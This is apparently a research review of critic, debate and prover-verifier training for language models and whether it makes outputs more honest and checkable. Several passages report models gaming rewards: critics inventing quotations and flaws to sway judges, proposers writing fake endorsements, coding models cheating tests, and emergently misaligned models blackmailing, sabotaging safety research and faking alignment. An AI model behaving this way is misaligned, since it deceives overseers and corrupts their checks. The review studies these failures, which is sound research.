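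The critic's reward therefore depends on the whole exchange. A judge model, gpt-oss-120B, receives the prompt, the draft, the critique and the revision. It gives a single score from 1 to 10 based on whether the critique identifies a real weakness, whether the proposer acted on it, whether that aspect of the text improved, and whether everything still fits the prompt. The critic writes four critiques of each draft, and the same proposer revises the draft in response to each one, so differences between the scores mostly reflect the critiques.

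This addresses the problem of shared credit in CoNL. The critic should receive little reward when a revision improves for reasons unrelated to the critique, provided the judge can identify those cases. However, the reward may encourage critics to request changes that are easy to make. The judge is supposed to mark down trivial requests, so the strength of this incentive depends on how well the judge recognises them.

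The proposer learns from its own revisions. The judge compares each revision with the original draft, without seeing the critique, and the researchers keep a sample of the revisions it prefers. DPO then makes the proposer more likely to write something like the revision on the first attempt. In the full method, the critic and the proposer take turns training for three rounds, so the critic can adapt as the proposer improves. At deployment, the proposer writes without the critic or the judge.

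The main test was WritingBench, a set of 1,000 writing prompts with its own automatic evaluator. Both models were Qwen3-8B, except where the table lists a larger critic.

| How the critic was trained | Score after one revision, before training the proposer | Score of the trained proposer's first draft |
|---|---|---|
| No critic: original draft | 72.33 | 72.33 |
| Not trained, but much larger (gpt-oss-120B) | 73.82 | 75.41 |
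| Rewarded for critiques that look good | 74.23 | 75.18 |
| Rewarded for better revisions | 74.44 | 75.63 |
| Rewarded for advice that the proposer used successfully | 75.11 | 75.96 |
| Same reward, with critic and proposer taking turns | not tested | 76.72 |

The new reward gave the best results in both columns. But a large critic with no training already gave 3.08 points of the full method's 4.39-point gain. The new reward added 0.55 points to that, and taking turns added another 0.76. The researchers repeated the evaluation three times with fresh outputs from the same trained models, and the scores barely changed. They didn't repeat the training, so it is hard to know how much a second training run would change gaps this small.

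The content of the critiques mattered, unlike in the largest models that Bai and colleagues tested. The score rose by 2.78 points when the proposer revised its draft using a critique of that draft, compared with 0.97 with no critique, 1.01 with a general request to improve the text, and 0.55 with a critique written for a different draft.

These comparisons cover only the revisions, not the training that followed. The researchers didn't train a proposer on revisions made without a critique. Such a proposer might also have improved, because the judge would still have selected the revisions it preferred, so it's unclear how much of the final gain came from critique and how much from the judge's selection.

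The same method helped on two other benchmarks. On HelloBench, which tests long answers and creative text, scores rose from 34.9 to 39.8 for open-ended questions and from 39.1 to 54.6 for creative writing. On DeepResearch-Gym, the model writes reports from supplied web pages, and each question has a list of key points a good report should contain. The share of key points covered rose from 71.9% to 76.1%. Of the study's results, this one comes closest to measuring capability because the list doesn't depend on anyone's taste, although a model decides whether a report covers each point.

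Almost all the evaluators were language models. The model that supplied the reward also chose the revisions for training, while GPT-4o-mini scored HelloBench and GPT-4.1-mini scored the research reports. To check the reward, the researchers had Claude Opus 4.8 score 800 exchanges from before training. It agreed with the original judge on 77.9% of the pairs that neither model scored as a tie. This suggests that the original judge's scores weren't unusual at the start, but it doesn't show that the two would still agree after the critic had learned over three rounds what the original judge scores highly.

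Three university students also compared anonymous texts for 50 prompts, with the majority deciding each comparison. They preferred the texts from the proposer trained with the new reward to those from the untrained one for 42 prompts, with 5 ties and 3 losses. They also preferred texts produced after training in turns to those produced after training in a single stage, by 36 to 5 with 8 ties. These margins are large enough that the gains are unlikely to exist only in language models' judgments. But the students were asked which text better fulfilled the instruction overall, so the result still measures only the preferences of three people.

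### A critic can help without knowing what is wrong

A critic that improves revisions isn't necessarily good at telling good drafts from bad ones. In an invented example, 60 of 100 solutions are right, but the critic reports an error in all 100. The proposer rechecks its work, keeps 57 of the 60 right answers and fixes 12 of the 40 wrong ones. Accuracy rises from 60% to 69%, even though 60% of the critic's verdicts were wrong.

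Xi and colleagues found something like this in practice. They call the two abilities *helpfulness* and *discriminability* (also called discernment). They trained critics on school mathematics while keeping the proposer fixed, and tried three versions of a reward based on the proposer's revised answer.

The first version rewarded the critic whenever the revised answer was right. The second rewarded it for the change in correctness from the first answer to the revision. Both made the critic too cautious. It kept the proposer from changing right answers to wrong ones but didn't get much better at correcting wrong answers. The third version gave a reward of 1 for turning a wrong answer into a right one and only 0.2 for keeping a right answer right. That critic corrected more errors, but it also led the proposer to abandon more correct answers. In each case, the critic got better at recognising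 either right answers or wrong ones and worse at recognising the other.

The method trains the critic in two stages. In the first, the critic gets a reward only for correctly judging whether the original answer is right. In the second, it also gets a reward when the revision is right, while the first reward and a penalty for drifting too far from the stage-one critic help it keep what it has learned. The table compares this critic with one trained only to imitate examples and two trained with earlier methods, Retroformer and CTRL, which base the reward on the revision. All the models are Qwen2.5-3B.

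| Critic | MATH: revised answers right | MATH: critic's verdicts right | AQuA: revised answers right | AQuA: critic's verdicts right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.9% | – | 50.0% | – |
| Imitation only | 44.2% | 66.5% | 46.5% | 62.0% |
| Retroformer | 44.5% | 65.1% | 51.2% | 58.4% |
| CTRL | 46.1% | 69.3% | 53.5% | 62.2% |
| Two-stage training | 48.6% | 82.8% | 56.7% | 69.9% |

On AQuA, a set of multiple-choice algebra questions, Retroformer raised the accuracy of revised answers by 4.7 points over imitation, but its verdicts became 3.5 points less accurate. CTRL improved both, so rewarding revisions can also make verdicts more accurate. But it improved verdicts by less than 3 points on either test, while the two-stage method improved them by 8 to 16.

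After the first stage alone, the critic's verdicts on AQuA were right 68.2% of the time. When the second stage rewarded only the revision, without the protections, that accuracy fell to 61.6%, and the revised answers got slightly worse too.

This result and CoNL's can both be right, even though removing CoNL's reward for improving other solutions made the group's rankings worse. CoNL also rewards final rankings directly, for agreeing with the majority. It measures how well four agents together rank revised solutions, while Xi and colleagues measured one critic's verdict on a first draft.

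The first stage needs an answer key, which non-verifiable tasks lack. Xi and colleagues tried one open-ended task, summarising news articles, and used a reward model's scores in place of the key. Training cut the critic's average error in predicting those scores from 2.77 to 0.98 on a ten-point scale. Summaries scored 20.81 after revision with the trained critic, 19.94 with an untrained critic and 19.69 with no revision. The same reward model produced all of these scores, so "discernment" here means predicting that model's scores. If the reward model overrates long summaries, a critic that predicts it perfectly will overrate them too.

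The critic in the writing experiments has a related gap. It is prompted for feedback that could improve the draft, but it never has to say whether the draft was already good. It may therefore be poor at judging drafts even if its feedback is excellent. That hardly matters for producing better revisions, but anyone who wanted to reuse this critic to help a judge decide what to reward would first need to test whether it can tell good drafts from bad ones.

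### What each study measured

None of these studies tested honesty or checkability. The drop in false claims in RLAC's biographies shows only that they became more accurate.

| Study | Source of the training signal | What it measured | Kind of gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constitutional AI | Self-revisions, then a model's choice between replies | Crowdworkers' choices between replies | Human preference |
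| *RLAC* | A tool's check of one objection | True and false claims; programs that pass tests | Capability, with the same fact-checker in training and testing |
| Sui and Hooi | Agents' rankings of one another's solutions | Accuracy of the group's top-ranked solution | Capability of a group, on problems from the training benchmarks |
| *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* | A judge model's score for the critique and revision | Scores from other models; three students' choices; coverage of key points | Mostly a judge's preference, with some evidence of capability |
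| Xi and colleagues | An answer key, or a reward model for summaries | Accuracy of revised answers and of the critic's verdicts; reward-model scores | Capability with a critic's help, and the critic's discernment; for summaries, a judge's preference |

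## Does training to win make a model more honest?

The debate experiments on mathematics measured accuracy and did not test honesty directly. Their transcripts show what the players wrote at different stages of training, but can't show whether a model believed a faulty proof. Some statements, however, are false whatever the model believed, such as a quotation that doesn't appear in its source.

### What the proposer learned to write

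In the DeepMind experiment, Kenton and colleagues found that the proposer trained without a critic began including text written as if by the judge or the critic. About 90% of its solutions contained such text by 30% of the way through training, and almost all did by 60%. The proposer also took unjustified shortcuts, wrote in an authoritative tone and sometimes declared that the problem was flawed. Meanwhile, the judge's responses shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

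In one problem, a boss adds nine numbered letters to the top of a pile during the day, and a secretary types from the top whenever there is time. By lunch the secretary has typed letter 8. The question is how many typing orders are possible for the afternoon. The proposer noted that any of letters 1 to 7 might remain, which gives $2^7=128$ possibilities, and assumed that letter 9 would always come next. But the secretary may have typed letter 9 before lunch, or it may arrive after some older letters have been typed. Including those cases gives 704.

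The prompts call the proposer Alice and the critic Bob. This run had no critic, but the proposer wrote in its solution, "The logic is sound. Bob can't find flaws." It then added comments for the judge, such as "Good logic", and predicted an "easy win". The real judge repeated the argument, but put letter 9 last where the proposer had put it first, and approved the answer.

When a real critic took part, the proposer's solutions late in training no longer contained this kind of text, even with the weakened judge. This is probably because writing "Bob can't find flaws" doesn't help when Bob's objections appear directly underneath. The proposer still relied on shortcuts and occasionally called a problem flawed. Kenton and colleagues say they don't fully understand which tricks debate prevents, and they give no figure for the debate runs to compare with the 90%.

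The solutions contained fewer invented endorsements, which is the best evidence that debate makes the deployed part of the output more honest. However, the proposer's rebuttals changed in the opposite direction. With the weakened judge, the proposer used bold type and capitals and accused the critic of misconduct. The same model wrote a fairly sober solution and then defended it aggressively, so it probably learned what worked in each turn rather than learning to be honest in general.

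### Why the critic learned to bluff

The critic's default prompt described it as an "Honest Broker" whose "primary duty is to the truth, not to winning at any cost." The critic was supposed to concede if the solution was right. It often did so early in training, but by the end it rarely conceded. Kenton and colleagues also tried instructing the critic to give the strongest evidence against the solution, and it ended up behaving the same way.

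The reward explains why the honesty instruction failed. Suppose a solution is right and the model writes four critiques of it. Three admit that the solution is right, so the judge gives the proposer all eight votes and each of these critiques earns 0. The fourth makes up an objection, which loses the debate by seven votes to one but still earns 0.125. Subtracting the average reward of about 0.03 gives the made-up objection +0.09 and each honest critique −0.03. Training then makes the model more likely to invent objections and less likely to admit that a solution is right.

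True objections earn rewards in the same way, and the trained critic made plenty of them. In one problem, the proposer had to find the smallest possible value of an expression, and it assumed that a certain quantity could reach a limit it had calculated. The critic correctly pointed out that at this limit, an equation that needed three positive solutions had only one real solution, and the judge confirmed this. In another debate, the solution was right, but the critic announced a "single, outcome-changing error", a phrase from its own instructions, and complained about a special case that the proposer had handled correctly. This time the judge checked the algebra and rejected the objection.

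The critic also quibbled about the wording of problems, for example by asking whether the numbers should be real or complex. This sometimes won a few votes but rarely a majority. With the weakened judge, bluffing became the critic's main strategy. It routinely made up quotations from the solution or falsely claimed that the proposer had misread the question, and this easily swayed the judge. The critic's valid objections in those runs were almost all about copying mistakes.

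The critic in the Qwen experiment learned similar habits. It learned to attack every proposal in strong language, repeatedly calling solutions incomplete or inadequate as proofs. In the longer version of that game, the critic spoke both before and after the proposer's rebuttal. It learned to say in its first turn that the proposal appeared correct, then declare it incorrect in its last. The criticism therefore came only after the rebuttal, when the proposer could no longer reply. The same pattern appeared more slowly with a stronger judge.

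The Qwen team blamed two rules of the game. The critic gains from rejection whether or not the proposal is right, and it speaks last. The DeepMind transcripts suggest that the first rule alone is enough to produce bluffing. When the proposer had a final rebuttal, the critic still learned to open with much the same attack as before, including the same bluffs. Speaking last probably does make a bluff more effective.

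Changing the rules might help. The Qwen team suggested penalizing the critic heavily when the proposer can show that an objection is spurious, or having both sides give their final statements at the same time. They didn't know whether the critic would find a way around these changes. Kenton and colleagues tried allowing draws, but in preliminary runs this worked no better than having no critic. The untrained critics in Elasky and colleagues' experiments could agree with the proposer and often helped the judge, but they hadn't been through thousands of training rounds in which agreeing earned no reward.

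### What a word limit can do

The word limit on critiques kept the critic's bluffs from ruining training. Kenton and colleagues tried three limits, and all gave similar accuracy. With 150 words, however, the critic became more aggressive, used bold type and emphatic language, and occasionally dominated the game. The proposer's accuracy stayed stable.

The limit therefore made bluffing less damaging without making the critic more honest. Kenton and colleagues expect debate training with current models and rules to normally lead to judge hacking unless developers restrict the players.

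The word limit also makes it harder for an honest critic to explain a subtle error. An accusation is usually shorter than the evidence for it, so a very tight limit might even favour bluffs. This could matter more for a long research report than for a competition problem. A critic with 150 words could point out one bad citation, but would struggle to show that the report's conclusion depends on a biased choice of studies.

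Kenton and colleagues want to replace the limit with stronger judges or better rules. Length and capital letters should have less effect on a stronger judge, but an experiment with a judge as strong as the players would no longer test whether debate lets a weaker model supervise a stronger one.

### Does it matter if the critic lies?

In their post about the experiment, Kenton and colleagues argue that the critic's honesty mostly doesn't matter. Only the proposer's first answer reaches users, so the critic's job is to challenge that answer as hard as possible. They compare the critic to a highly motivated defence lawyer, who argues for a client whether or not the client is guilty. On this view, a critic can lie and still do its job, as long as the proposer's answers become more accurate.

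The accuracy results give this argument some support. The proposer improved in both experiments even though the critic had learned to make false objections. Such objections may also encourage more careful solutions, because they give the proposer an incentive to justify every step.

But the critics didn't argue as well as good lawyers do. Kenton and colleagues describe many of the critics' attempts to sway the judge as silly and superficial, such as demanding rejection because of a supposedly catastrophic and irrefutable flaw. They consider this judge hacking. The critic facing the weakened judge also routinely invented evidence, which lawyers may not do. The analogy assumes that somebody enforces the rules of the courtroom, but in these games only the judge could enforce them, and the critic could fool the judge.

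A more basic objection is that the proposer and the critic share one set of weights, so throwing away the critic's text doesn't throw away what the model learned from writing it. Critiques make up about half of the training examples in the two-turn game, and adding a rebuttal raises the share of text that no user will see to two thirds. In the runs with the weakened judge, much of that text was fabrication or bluster. A model trained this way might be more willing to make things up when it later argues for a point, reviews someone's work or defends its own mistake to a user.

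The model might also learn to behave this way only when its prompt assigns it the role of Bob. The proposer's first turn is somewhat reassuring because it stayed free of the worst tricks while the same model was learning to bluff as the critic. But that turn had its own reward, which discouraged those tricks. A better test would put the model outside the debate, with neither role's prompt and no judge scoring its answer.

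Nobody seems to have published a test of whether the critic's habits spread in this way. Kenton and colleagues discuss shared weights only as a possible obstacle to learning. The Qwen team wanted to measure truthfulness or honesty but put it off because these are harder to define than accuracy. Developers could avoid this risk by training the critic as a separate model and discarding it, but they would lose the practical advantages of sharing weights.

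### Players told to mislead

Kenton and colleagues also ran an experiment that looks like a test of honesty. They told the proposer to solve each problem privately, plan a subtle mistake, and present a wrong final answer as if it were sincere. They did not change the reward or the judge's instructions.

Early in training the proposer obeyed, often clumsily. It made unexplained leaps and sometimes revealed its instruction with remarks such as "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". One problem asked for the smallest whole number $n$ such that $n$ and its square root, cube root and so on up to its eighth root are all different after rounding down. The answer is 4,096. The proposer's calculation found no solution, but it then answered 1,024, whose seventh and eighth roots both round down to 2. The judge at one point wrongly stated that 1,024 was the known answer, but it eventually identified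 the repeated 2 and ruled against the proposer.

By late in training, the proposer was ignoring the instruction and solving problems normally, and its accuracy peaked at about the same level as with the ordinary prompt. This happened with and without a critic, so the reward was enough to override the instruction without debate. As in the main experiment, accuracy peaked higher with debate and the judge stayed reliable for longer. With the weakened judge and no critic, the proposer spent roughly the first 20% of training learning to ignore the instruction, then learned to fool the judge.

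In another run with the weakened judge, both players were instructed to mislead it. The critic was told to defend wrong solutions and attack right ones. Throughout training, it claimed to find arithmetic errors that didn't exist, and the judge kept accepting these false claims. The proposer still became about as accurate as it did with ordinary instructions, although the judge's verdicts were worse.

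| Player | Instruction | What earned more reward | Behaviour late in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposer | Give a wrong answer that looks right | Answers the judge accepts, which right answers achieve more often | Solved problems normally |
| Critic | Confirm right solutions | Rejection, whether or not the solution is right | Rarely conceded |
| Critic with the weakened judge | Invent flaws in right solutions | The same | Went on inventing flaws |

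In every row, the behaviour followed the reward. Training overrode the proposer's instruction to deceive and the critic's instruction to be truthful. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the game rewards right answers more than deliberately wrong ones, which debate needs in order to work, but it isn't evidence that the proposer came to prefer telling the truth.

A model disposed to be honest would tell the truth even when a false statement earned more reward. In the runs, however, the critic was rewarded for false objections and learned to make them. The proposer likewise learned to write fake endorsements, which earned reward when there was no critic. The misleading prompt tested the opposite case, in which the truth usually earned more reward.

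The proposer in this experiment also had no motive to deceive beyond an instruction, which it could learn to ignore. Kenton and colleagues call this a relatively mild stress test and leave the study of models with trained-in deceptive habits to later work. Such a model could be harder to correct. If it understood that right answers win during training, it could give them until training ended, and its accuracy curve would look just like an honest model's.

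Debate also depends on the models having some good behaviour at the start. Kenton and colleagues explain in the post that the reward is accurate only if both players try as hard as they can to win, and that two misaligned players could cooperate to fool the judge. They plan to start with models that don't yet do this and prevent them from learning to. Debate training would then help preserve a model's good behaviour, but it couldn't be relied on to repair a model that was already deceptive.

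### Could a better reward prevent wider misbehaviour?

Kenton and colleagues want to use debate mainly to avoid rewarding bad behaviour by mistake during ordinary training. They expect most of the benefit to come from this rather than from training on special datasets about honesty or deception. Their example is a coding agent that discovers it can edit the tests it is supposed to pass. If this earns reward often enough, the agent might learn that the end justifies the means and act on that in other tasks.

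Researchers call this kind of spread, in which training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour also produces other kinds, *emergent misalignment*. MacDiarmid and colleagues reported in 2025 that it can follow from reward hacking. Their models learned to cheat on programming tasks, then sabotaged safety research, reasoned about harmful goals, and pretended to share their developers' aims to avoid being changed by training.

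In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) reproduced the effect with Llama-3.3-70B, an open model. They made the tests for 103 programming problems wrong so that an honest solution would fail. The model could pass by ending the program before the tests ran, or by recognising the test inputs and returning the expected outputs. The prompt hinted at both tricks, and the model that learned them soon cheated almost every time.

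The researchers then looked for misbehaviour unrelated to programming. In one test, the model learns that a company is about to install a system for detecting misaligned AI, and it finds information it could use for blackmail to stop the installation. In another, the model assists a trading firm that will expand the AI's role if one more human manager is caught breaking the rules, and it could frame someone. In a third set of tests, another model scored long conversations for deception, cooperation with harmful requests and similar faults.

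Misbehaviour rose as the model learned to cheat, but not in runs where it never learned to. The team also trained models on a version of the tasks with the loopholes closed, and these models misbehaved less than the ones that cheated. This comparison matters most for debate because it suggests that removing the opportunity to cheat also removes the wider misbehaviour.

The effect doesn't appear every time. When other researchers taught Olmo and GPT-OSS models to cheat on programming tasks, only some runs led to wider misbehaviour. GPT-OSS-120B and Kimi K2.5 often cheated after training on a more varied set of tasks, but their scores on tests for wider misbehaviour stayed close to zero. It isn't clear whether the difference comes from the models, the variety of tricks or the way the models learned about them.

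Even where the effect is real, it may not carry over to debate, because these models cheated a program and the prompt had described the tricks to them. A proposer that persuades a judge with a bad proof may not recognise this as cheating. Posing as the critic looks more like cheating, but nobody seems to have checked whether the DeepMind proposer that learned this trick also misbehaved elsewhere.

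The second gap is that debate reduced the proposer's reward hacking partly by setting it against a critic that hacked the judge in its own way, while the argument requires the whole model to hack less. The two roles share weights, so some of the bad behaviour may have moved from the proposer to the critic. Anyone hoping to prevent emergent misalignment would have to count the critic's bluffs as well as the proposer's.

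To test this directly, researchers could run the same misbehaviour tests on models trained with a judge alone, with debate, and with an answer key. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison. Kenton and colleagues list reducing scheming, flattery and deception as topics for future study, so they haven't yet measured the benefit they care about most.

Developers can also limit the spread with a simpler method called *inoculation prompting*. Jose and Stastny told some models during training that their only goal was to pass the tests and that reward hacking was acceptable in this case. These models still cheated, but they scored about as well on the misbehaviour tests as models that had never learned to cheat. This result suggests that the wider harm depends partly on whether the model is breaking a rule when it cheats.

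If so, the "Honest Broker" prompt may have been a poor choice for the critic. It described misleading the judge as a failure of the critic's role, and then the reward taught the model to do it anyway. Telling the critic that it was a partisan lawyer, and that the judge knew this, might make its habits less likely to spread to other situations. Nobody has tried this in debate training, and some evidence suggests that the wording matters less than this argument implies. When GPT-OSS-120B was trained on hackable tasks with a prompt that called reward hacking evil and absolutely forbade it, the model kept cheating but didn't become more misaligned in other ways.

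Jose and Stastny's main experiment also shows why asking a debate-trained model what it thinks of lying would be a poor way to find out what training as a critic had taught it. Before the programming tasks, they trained Llama on about 56,000 invented documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find faults. The model came to describe reward hacking favourably, even under hostile questioning, so it seemed to have accepted the idea. But after it learned to cheat, it misbehaved more than models that had never seen the documents, with combined scores of 0.37 to 0.55 across runs, against 0.25 to 0.36 for the others.

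## Does the training make outputs easier to check?

People can rely on a trained model more safely when they can find its mistakes, even if nobody can tell whether it is honest. Debate should in principle help with this, because a gap in an argument gives the critic something to attack. In the DeepMind experiment, the judge stayed better at telling right solutions from wrong ones when a critic took part. But Kenton and colleagues measured this while the judge could see the critique, so the proposer's solutions may not have become easier to check on their own. More direct evidence comes from experiments that trained a model and then had people, or a weaker model, judge what it wrote.

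### What training for approval did

The best-known warning comes from a 2024 experiment by Wen and colleagues, in which training on rewards that imitated human approval led people to accept more wrong answers. The experiment had a programming task and a reading task. In the reading task, a small model chose between two answers to a question about a story of roughly 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice.

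For the reading task, one reward model was trained on people's judgements of similar arguments, and another on users' preferences between chatbot replies. For the programming task, the model was rewarded when its program passed the two easiest tests for the problem, because people in a pilot study had mostly run a couple of simple tests. After training, 35 freelancers judged the reading answers and ten students judged the programs. Each task had 250 questions, and the judges received a bonus for correct verdicts.

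| Task and reward | Wrong answers that people accepted, before and after | People's verdicts that were wrong, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of similar arguments | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Reading, general chat preferences | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

The middle column covers only questions the model got wrong both times. The students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and ran slightly more tests, so they hadn't become careless. But those programs had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so the students relied on tests instead of reading the code. One of the trained model's programs passed only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests, against 58.3% for the untrained model's program, yet it passed every test the evaluator wrote. When Wen and colleagues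 rewarded correctness instead, the model's wrong answers misled people far less often.

The reading results are now in doubt. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, concluded from the code that major bugs may explain much of the effect. The code cut each story to 482 tokens before the model saw it, and the reward model didn't see the story at all. The model therefore usually had to guess, and the reward depended on how plausible the guess sounded. When they reran one reading experiment with the full story, a newer model and reasoning before the answer, accuracy rose along with the reward, but they didn't repeat the human evaluation. They also found a milder version of the problem in the programming task, where the code cut off about 30% of the problem descriptions.

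The original team replied that they had kept the story from the reward model on purpose, to imitate people who have no time to check a long text, and that cutting texts short is common in practice. Their experiment still shows what can happen when a judge can't see the evidence, but its percentages are a poor guide to how much ordinary training misleads people. A judge could plausibly lack the evidence on non-verifiable tasks, since someone who grades a research report may not have read any of the works it cites.

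*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports a similar result. Training on feedback raised the share of responses with a perfect rating to above 80%, but it also increased four kinds of misleading language, including weasel words and *paltering*, which means using true statements to give a false impression. On political questions the increases were smaller, from about 4% to 10%. These figures count misleading language, some of which readers may recognize as misleading.

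### A helpful prover and a sneaky one

Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI tried to train a model to write solutions that are easier to check (*Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs*, 2024). They first showed that rewarding only correct final answers doesn't achieve this, even with a perfect answer key. When they trained a model this way on grade-school mathematics, its solutions grew longer, worked through each problem in several ways, and eventually became largely unintelligible, though the answers were still mostly right. Contractors who had 45 seconds to judge each solution made nearly twice as many errors as they did on solutions from a less heavily trained model. Some of this increase may be due to length alone, because the time limit stayed the same.

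Their remedy was a *prover-verifier game* between a large model, the prover, and a small one, the verifier, which had used about a thousandth as much computation in its initial training. Each round has two steps:

1. The verifier learns to score right solutions above wrong ones. Its examples come from the original prover and from the provers of earlier rounds, and an answer key labels them.
2. The prover trains against this verifier in one of two roles, which its prompt assigns at random. The *helpful* prover earns reward for right solutions that the verifier scores highly, and the *sneaky* prover for wrong solutions that the verifier scores highly.

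Both models restart from their original weights each round, so only the verifier's collection of examples carries over. A trick that worked in one round becomes a labelled example in the next, and the sneaky prover has to find another.

In one problem, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, so he is 45. In the first round, the sneaky prover correctly calculated that Shawna was 9, but then wrote that five times nine is 36. By the third round, its arithmetic was right, so a checker who only redid the calculations would have missed its error. It had multiplied Aliya's age by five instead of three, which made Shawna 15 and her father 75.

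The reward gives more weight to convincing the verifier than to being right. Each solution's score is compared with the average for several solutions to the same problem in the same role. A solution that scores above average gets the difference as a reward if its correctness fits the role, and as a penalty if it doesn't. A solution at or below the average gets −1 either way. A helpful prover therefore gets −1 for a right solution that scores below average, but only −0.2 for a wrong one that scores 0.2 above it. Kirchner and colleagues also tried putting correctness first, but training went worse. They suspected that the two roles had drifted into different styles, which let the verifier tell them apart without learning to find errors.

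Over successive rounds, the sneaky prover needed more training to fool the verifier, and people judged the helpful prover's solutions faster and more accurately. By the end, they judged these solutions about as well as they had judged the original model's, although the new solutions were right much more often. This is encouraging because the training used a small model in place of people, yet it made solutions easier for people in a hurry to check.

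The helpful prover was less accurate as a result. Kim and Lee put its accuracy at about 60%, compared with 80% for the model trained only for correct answers. This gap is the *legibility tax*. According to OpenAI's summary, the game achieved half the improvement that training for correctness alone would have brought.

The game has weaknesses that matter more on tasks without a checker. People became worse at spotting the sneaky prover's errors over the rounds, so the method may help a cooperative model write clearly but do little against a deceptive one. The verifier also has to be the right size. One as large as the prover led to accurate solutions that were hard to read, and one about ten thousand times smaller made training unstable, although the team hadn't tuned the settings for every size.

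The biggest weakness is that both steps of the game use the answer key. Kirchner and colleagues also ran a version in which the prover had no roles and earned reward only for convincing the verifier. This version comes closest to a task with no key, though the verifier still learned from one. The verifier became harder to fool, but people judged the solutions about equally well in every round, so there was no sign that the training helped them. Both this finding and the one about sneaky solutions are weak because they come from a pilot study with design flaws.

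### Restating an answer without changing it

Kirchner and colleagues suggested that part of the tax arose because the prover had to use the same text to work out the answer and to explain it to someone else. In February 2026, Kim and Lee separated these tasks. They first trained a *solver* for correct answers and froze it. A second model, the *translator*, then rewrote each solution in a form that a small verifier could check.

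The translator also has two roles. The faithful translator must keep the solver's final answer. The sneaky translator must argue for a wrong answer, and the program gives it the right answer so that it can avoid it. As in OpenAI's game, the verifier trains on examples from both roles, and the translators then train against it.

The solver answered 57.0% of 1,024 grade-school math test problems correctly, and the translated solutions were correct on 56.9%. The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time. A prover trained in the ordinary game scored 22.3%.

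This design can separate a gain in checkability from a gain in capability. If training raises the share of right answers from 60% to 80%, a checker who approves everything will go from 60% correct verdicts to 80%, even if the text is no clearer. A translator hardly changes the answers, so if the same checker judges the translations more accurately than the originals, the rewriting must be the reason.

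Kim and Lee haven't yet run that comparison with people. They describe a qualitative improvement in legibility, with translations becoming shorter and better structured over the rounds. The sneaky translator also needed more training to find convincing wrong proofs in the second round than in the first, which suggests the verifier had become harder to fool.

The absence of a tax is also less impressive than it looks. The ordinary game lowered the score by 35 of 57 percentage points here, against about 20 of 80 at OpenAI, so the comparison may be unfair to the ordinary game. Kim and Lee acknowledge that their ordinary prover could not reason before writing its proof, which could be another main cause of its low score. The models were small and old (Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, and a verifier with 1.5 billion). With an even smaller verifier, the solutions improved little.

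It's unclear what a translator would do on a task without an answer key. The solver was wrong on 43% of the problems, and a faithful translator has to keep those wrong answers. During training, the program used the key to penalise translations that made a wrong answer convincing. Without the key, training would reward the translator for making any of the solver's answers convincing, right or wrong, and so would teach it to persuade.

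"Faithful" also refers only to the final answer, so the translation may give a neat argument unrelated to how the solver reached it. This hardly matters in mathematics, where a proof's validity doesn't depend on where it came from. But if a model recommends one job applicant over another, an argument written afterwards could hide the real reason.

### Debaters that learned to quote

*Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* is closer to training without an answer key, because the debaters' reward came only from a judge. Arnesen, Rein and Michael trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters to debate questions about short stories, with one copy defending the right answer and the other a wrong one. The judge, a version of GPT-4 Turbo, could see the speeches and the passages the debaters quoted, but not the rest of the story.

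The team trained the judge on verdicts from earlier experiments before training the debaters. The standard GPT-4 Turbo had agreed with a lone consultant 72% of the time, although the consultant defended the right answer only half the time. The judge didn't change after its training, so any later gain in its accuracy had to come from the debaters.

Training raised the debaters' win rate against other versions of themselves from 31% to 67%, and the judge became 4 percentage points more accurate on 433 test questions. Training also made the consultants more convincing. The judge sided with them 50% of the time, up from 36%, but was no more accurate.

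Fully trained debaters quoted 96% more words from the story than they had at the start, while consultants quoted 70% fewer. The consultants' drop was only just statistically significant. In their second speeches, 98% of the quoted material was repeated from their first. The debaters' skill also carried over to a judge they hadn't trained with. Their win rates with an untrained GPT-4o as judge had a correlation of 0.98 with their win rates under the original judge, compared with 0.51 for consultants. This suggests that the consultants had learned more tricks that worked only on their own judge.

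This is good evidence that competition can make arguments easier to judge even when the debaters' reward doesn't use an answer key. But most of the gain comes from giving the judge both sides. The judge was right 68% of the time with one consultant, 72% when its verdicts on two consultants, one for each answer, were averaged, 75% when it read both consultants together, and 77% with debate. So the debaters' replies to each other added at most about two points, and debates with one turn worked as well as those with two. A user who receives only the proposer's answer doesn't see the other side, and the experiment doesn't show how well the judge would do with a single trained debater's speech.

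Anthropic had trained debaters on questions from the same collection in 2023, using models based on Claude 2. Two copies each wrote one argument without seeing the other's. The arguments became more convincing, and the judge's accuracy rose from 73.1% to 77.7%. But the researchers were also training the judge on the correct answers. When they froze it at one stage of its training, stronger debaters didn't make it clearly more accurate, so the improvement probably came from the judge. Anthropic's debaters also quoted about as much at the end of training as at the start. The later debaters may have been more useful to their judge because they learned to quote more, though the two experiments differed in many other ways.

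In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a member of the later team acknowledged that much was still missing. Judges had become more accurate, but the aim was to train models that gave truer answers. Almost all of the positive results came from reading comprehension, while the hard cases the speaker had in mind were long reports on public policy or scientific experiments.

### What can a reader check in a research plan?

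A checker can quote sentences from a story or redo the steps of a mathematical solution, but much of the evidence for a research plan lies outside the text. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) found some evidence that this matters. They gave weak models the first part of a stronger model's reasoning and counted how often the weak models could then reach the right answer. This score helped predict whether a weak model could verify reasoning in mathematics and logic, but it was less useful when the reasoning depended on facts.

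They also found a weak negative correlation (−0.39) between a model's accuracy and this score, across about 84,000 pieces of reasoning from 12 models. The most accurate model, GPT-OSS-120B, ranked eleventh on the score. But highly accurate models can still write reasoning that weaker ones can use. Kimi-K2-Thinking and DeepSeek-R1, third and fourth in accuracy, ranked first and third on the score.

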